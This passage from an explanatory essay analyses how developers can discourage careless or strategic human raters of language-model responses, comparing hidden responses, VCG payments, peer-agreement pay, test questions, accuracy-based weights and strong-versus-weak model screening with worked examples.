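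Hiding the other responses does more to limit strategic rating. A rater who sees only A and C, and doesn't know that B exists, has no reason to hide her preference for A. But she can often guess that a response like B exists. Suppose she sells a product, and the two responses she sees recommend a strong competitor and a weak one. She can assume that some other response recommends her product, so she skips the question or favours the weak competitor.

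According to the abstract of *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, by Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues, voters who know less about other people's preferences are less able to manipulate. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) separates rules that nobody can manipulate from rules that are safe only while voters know little. It proves that, except in very small electorates, a large class of rules that award points by position belongs to neither group, so voters can have a reason to misreport under these rules even with limited information.

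Secrecy can't make a rule strategyproof, because it changes only what a rater knows, and a well-chosen lie would still gain her as much as before. Another drawback is that random questions will more often fall outside a rater's knowledge, and she will then need the "cannot judge" button.

### Payments and screening

Developers can also reward good answers or discard bad ones. The schemes differ in whom they penalise.

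| Scheme | Careless raters | Dishonest raters | Honest raters with minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging raters who change the result | Seldom | Yes, if they act alone | Only if they change the result |
| Paying for agreement with peers | Usually | Only if they depart from the majority | Yes |
| Test questions with known answers | Yes | Only on the test questions | Yes, if the tests concern taste |
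| Weights that follow accuracy | Yes | Yes, if they want lasting influence | Yes |
| Screening by choices between a strong and a weak model | Yes | Seldom | Yes, if they like the weak model's answers |

#### Charging for influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that her report causes everyone else. Suppose the fifteen raters' scores from 0 to 5 are values in dollars, and C's supporters value A and B at nothing. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are $37 for A, $35 for B and $30 for C, so A wins. If one B supporter claims that A is worth nothing to her, B wins. The other fourteen report values of $34 for A and $30 for B, so she pays the difference, $4. B is worth only $2 more to her than A, so she would have done better to report honestly.

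This protection fails if all four B supporters lie together. The reported totals are then $25 for A, $35 for B and $30 for C. If any one of the four were removed, B would still tie with C at $30, so none of them has cost the others anything or has to pay. One person with four accounts could achieve the same result.

The mechanism also assumes that raters can put a price on a model's behaviour, that a dollar is worth the same to each of them, and that the developer can collect the money, perhaps by deducting it from their wages. To calculate the charges exactly, the developer would have to retrain the model once for each rater, leaving out that rater's feedback. In a large dataset, one rater would seldom change the result, so most charges would be close to zero and would give raters no reason to read carefully. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*,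 cite four papers from 2024 that design payments for feedback on language models. They object that billing is complicated and that these schemes assume raters give feedback only once.

#### Agreement with peers and test questions

A simpler scheme pays a rater when her answer matches that of another rater chosen at random. This encourages raters to report what they think others will say. On the question about A and C, an honest C supporter matches 5 of the other 14 raters, or 36%. If she claims to prefer A, she matches 9, or 64%. A rater with no view has a reason to guess the majority's answer, since a blank earns nothing.

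One refinement of scoring two raters by how often their answers match on the same question is to subtract how often their answers match on different questions. A rater who always clicks the first response then earns nothing on average, because their answers match the other rater's as often on different questions as on the same one. The refinement still relies on raters' opinions tending to agree, so a rater whose tastes run against the majority's can get a negative score.

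Test questions compare raters' answers with the developer's instead. If a rater must get eight of ten two-option questions right, someone who guesses at random passes 5% of the time, while someone who is right nine times in ten passes 93% of the time. This works well against carelessness, but a strategic rater can pass by answering the obvious questions honestly and misreporting only on contested ones.

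Whether either check is fair depends on the rater's role. Coyne argues that testing annotators against the designers' own labels makes sense when their job is to extend the designers' judgment. Checking whether annotators agree with each other is reasonable in that role too, and also when they supply evidence about facts. Neither check suits annotators who represent a diverse population, because they can be expected to disagree. If the developer's answer key ranked A above C, the six C supporters would fail the test for answering honestly.

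Test questions can also discourage invented answers if skips earn partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a skip 0.7, a rater does best to answer only when she is at least 70% sure. If skips earn nothing, she does best to guess whenever she is unsure.

#### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan avoid money by changing each rater's influence over time. In each round, a rater reports the probability that one response is better than the other. The developer then finds out which response customers prefer and multiplies the rater's weight by

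$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error}),$$

where α sets how fast weights fall. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. Her expected squared error is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. With five raters and a hundred rounds, the α that Hao and Duan recommend is about 0.12. After a hundred such updates, the honest rater would have about three times the weight of the exaggerator.

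The paper proves that honesty maximises a rater's total weight over time. It also proves that, as rounds accumulate, the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater, which a plain average or a median does not guarantee. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, raters' weights came to match their accuracy.

The proof assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. This assumption also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median encourages dishonesty, the opposite of Moulin's result. Their raters want their own report to be the median, whereas Moulin's want the final grade to be close to their own. A rater who wants a particular response to win could build up weight by rating honestly and then use it to report dishonestly, most safely in the last round, when she has no future weight to lose.

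The model also assumes that each rater's own preference is her best forecast of what customers will choose. Suppose instead that a rater prefers a formal answer but knows that 80% of customers will choose a casual one. She keeps the most weight by reporting a 20% chance for the formal answer, which gives an expected error of 0.16. If she reports her own taste as 100%, the expected error is 0.80. The scheme therefore rewards good forecasts of customers' choices and reduces the influence of raters who report an unusual taste.

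Hao and Duan's raters can't skip questions. If they could, and the developer averaged errors only over answered questions, each rater would do best to answer only the questions she felt sure about. Even an honest rater expects an error of 0.25 on a question she considers evenly balanced, against 0.09 on one where she is 90% sure. The developer could remove this incentive by treating a blank as a report of 50%, which always has an error of 0.25, because an honest report never has a higher expected error than that.

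#### Screening users with a stronger and a weaker model

Test questions don't suit ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing these users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

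$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random should choose it in about 25. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and removes the users who seem least attentive.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model to supply the attentive answers. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their choices. The table shows how often that model's answers beat those of the original model, for three pairs of models with different values of μ.

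| μ | All users | After screening | Screening with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In the last row, both answers came from the same model, so the choices revealed nothing about attention.

The method needs to know μ, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Under that assumption, someone who likes the weaker model's short answers, and so chooses each model half the time, looks the same as someone who isn't reading. When μ varies, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if people with unusual tastes also ask recognisable questions.

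A strategic user is harder to detect. If she answers 48 comparisons honestly and lies in the two that matter to her, she still chooses the stronger model in about 35 of the 50 comparisons at worst. If she can also skip, she can leave out some of the comparisons in which she preferred the weaker model, and the method will overestimate her attentiveness.
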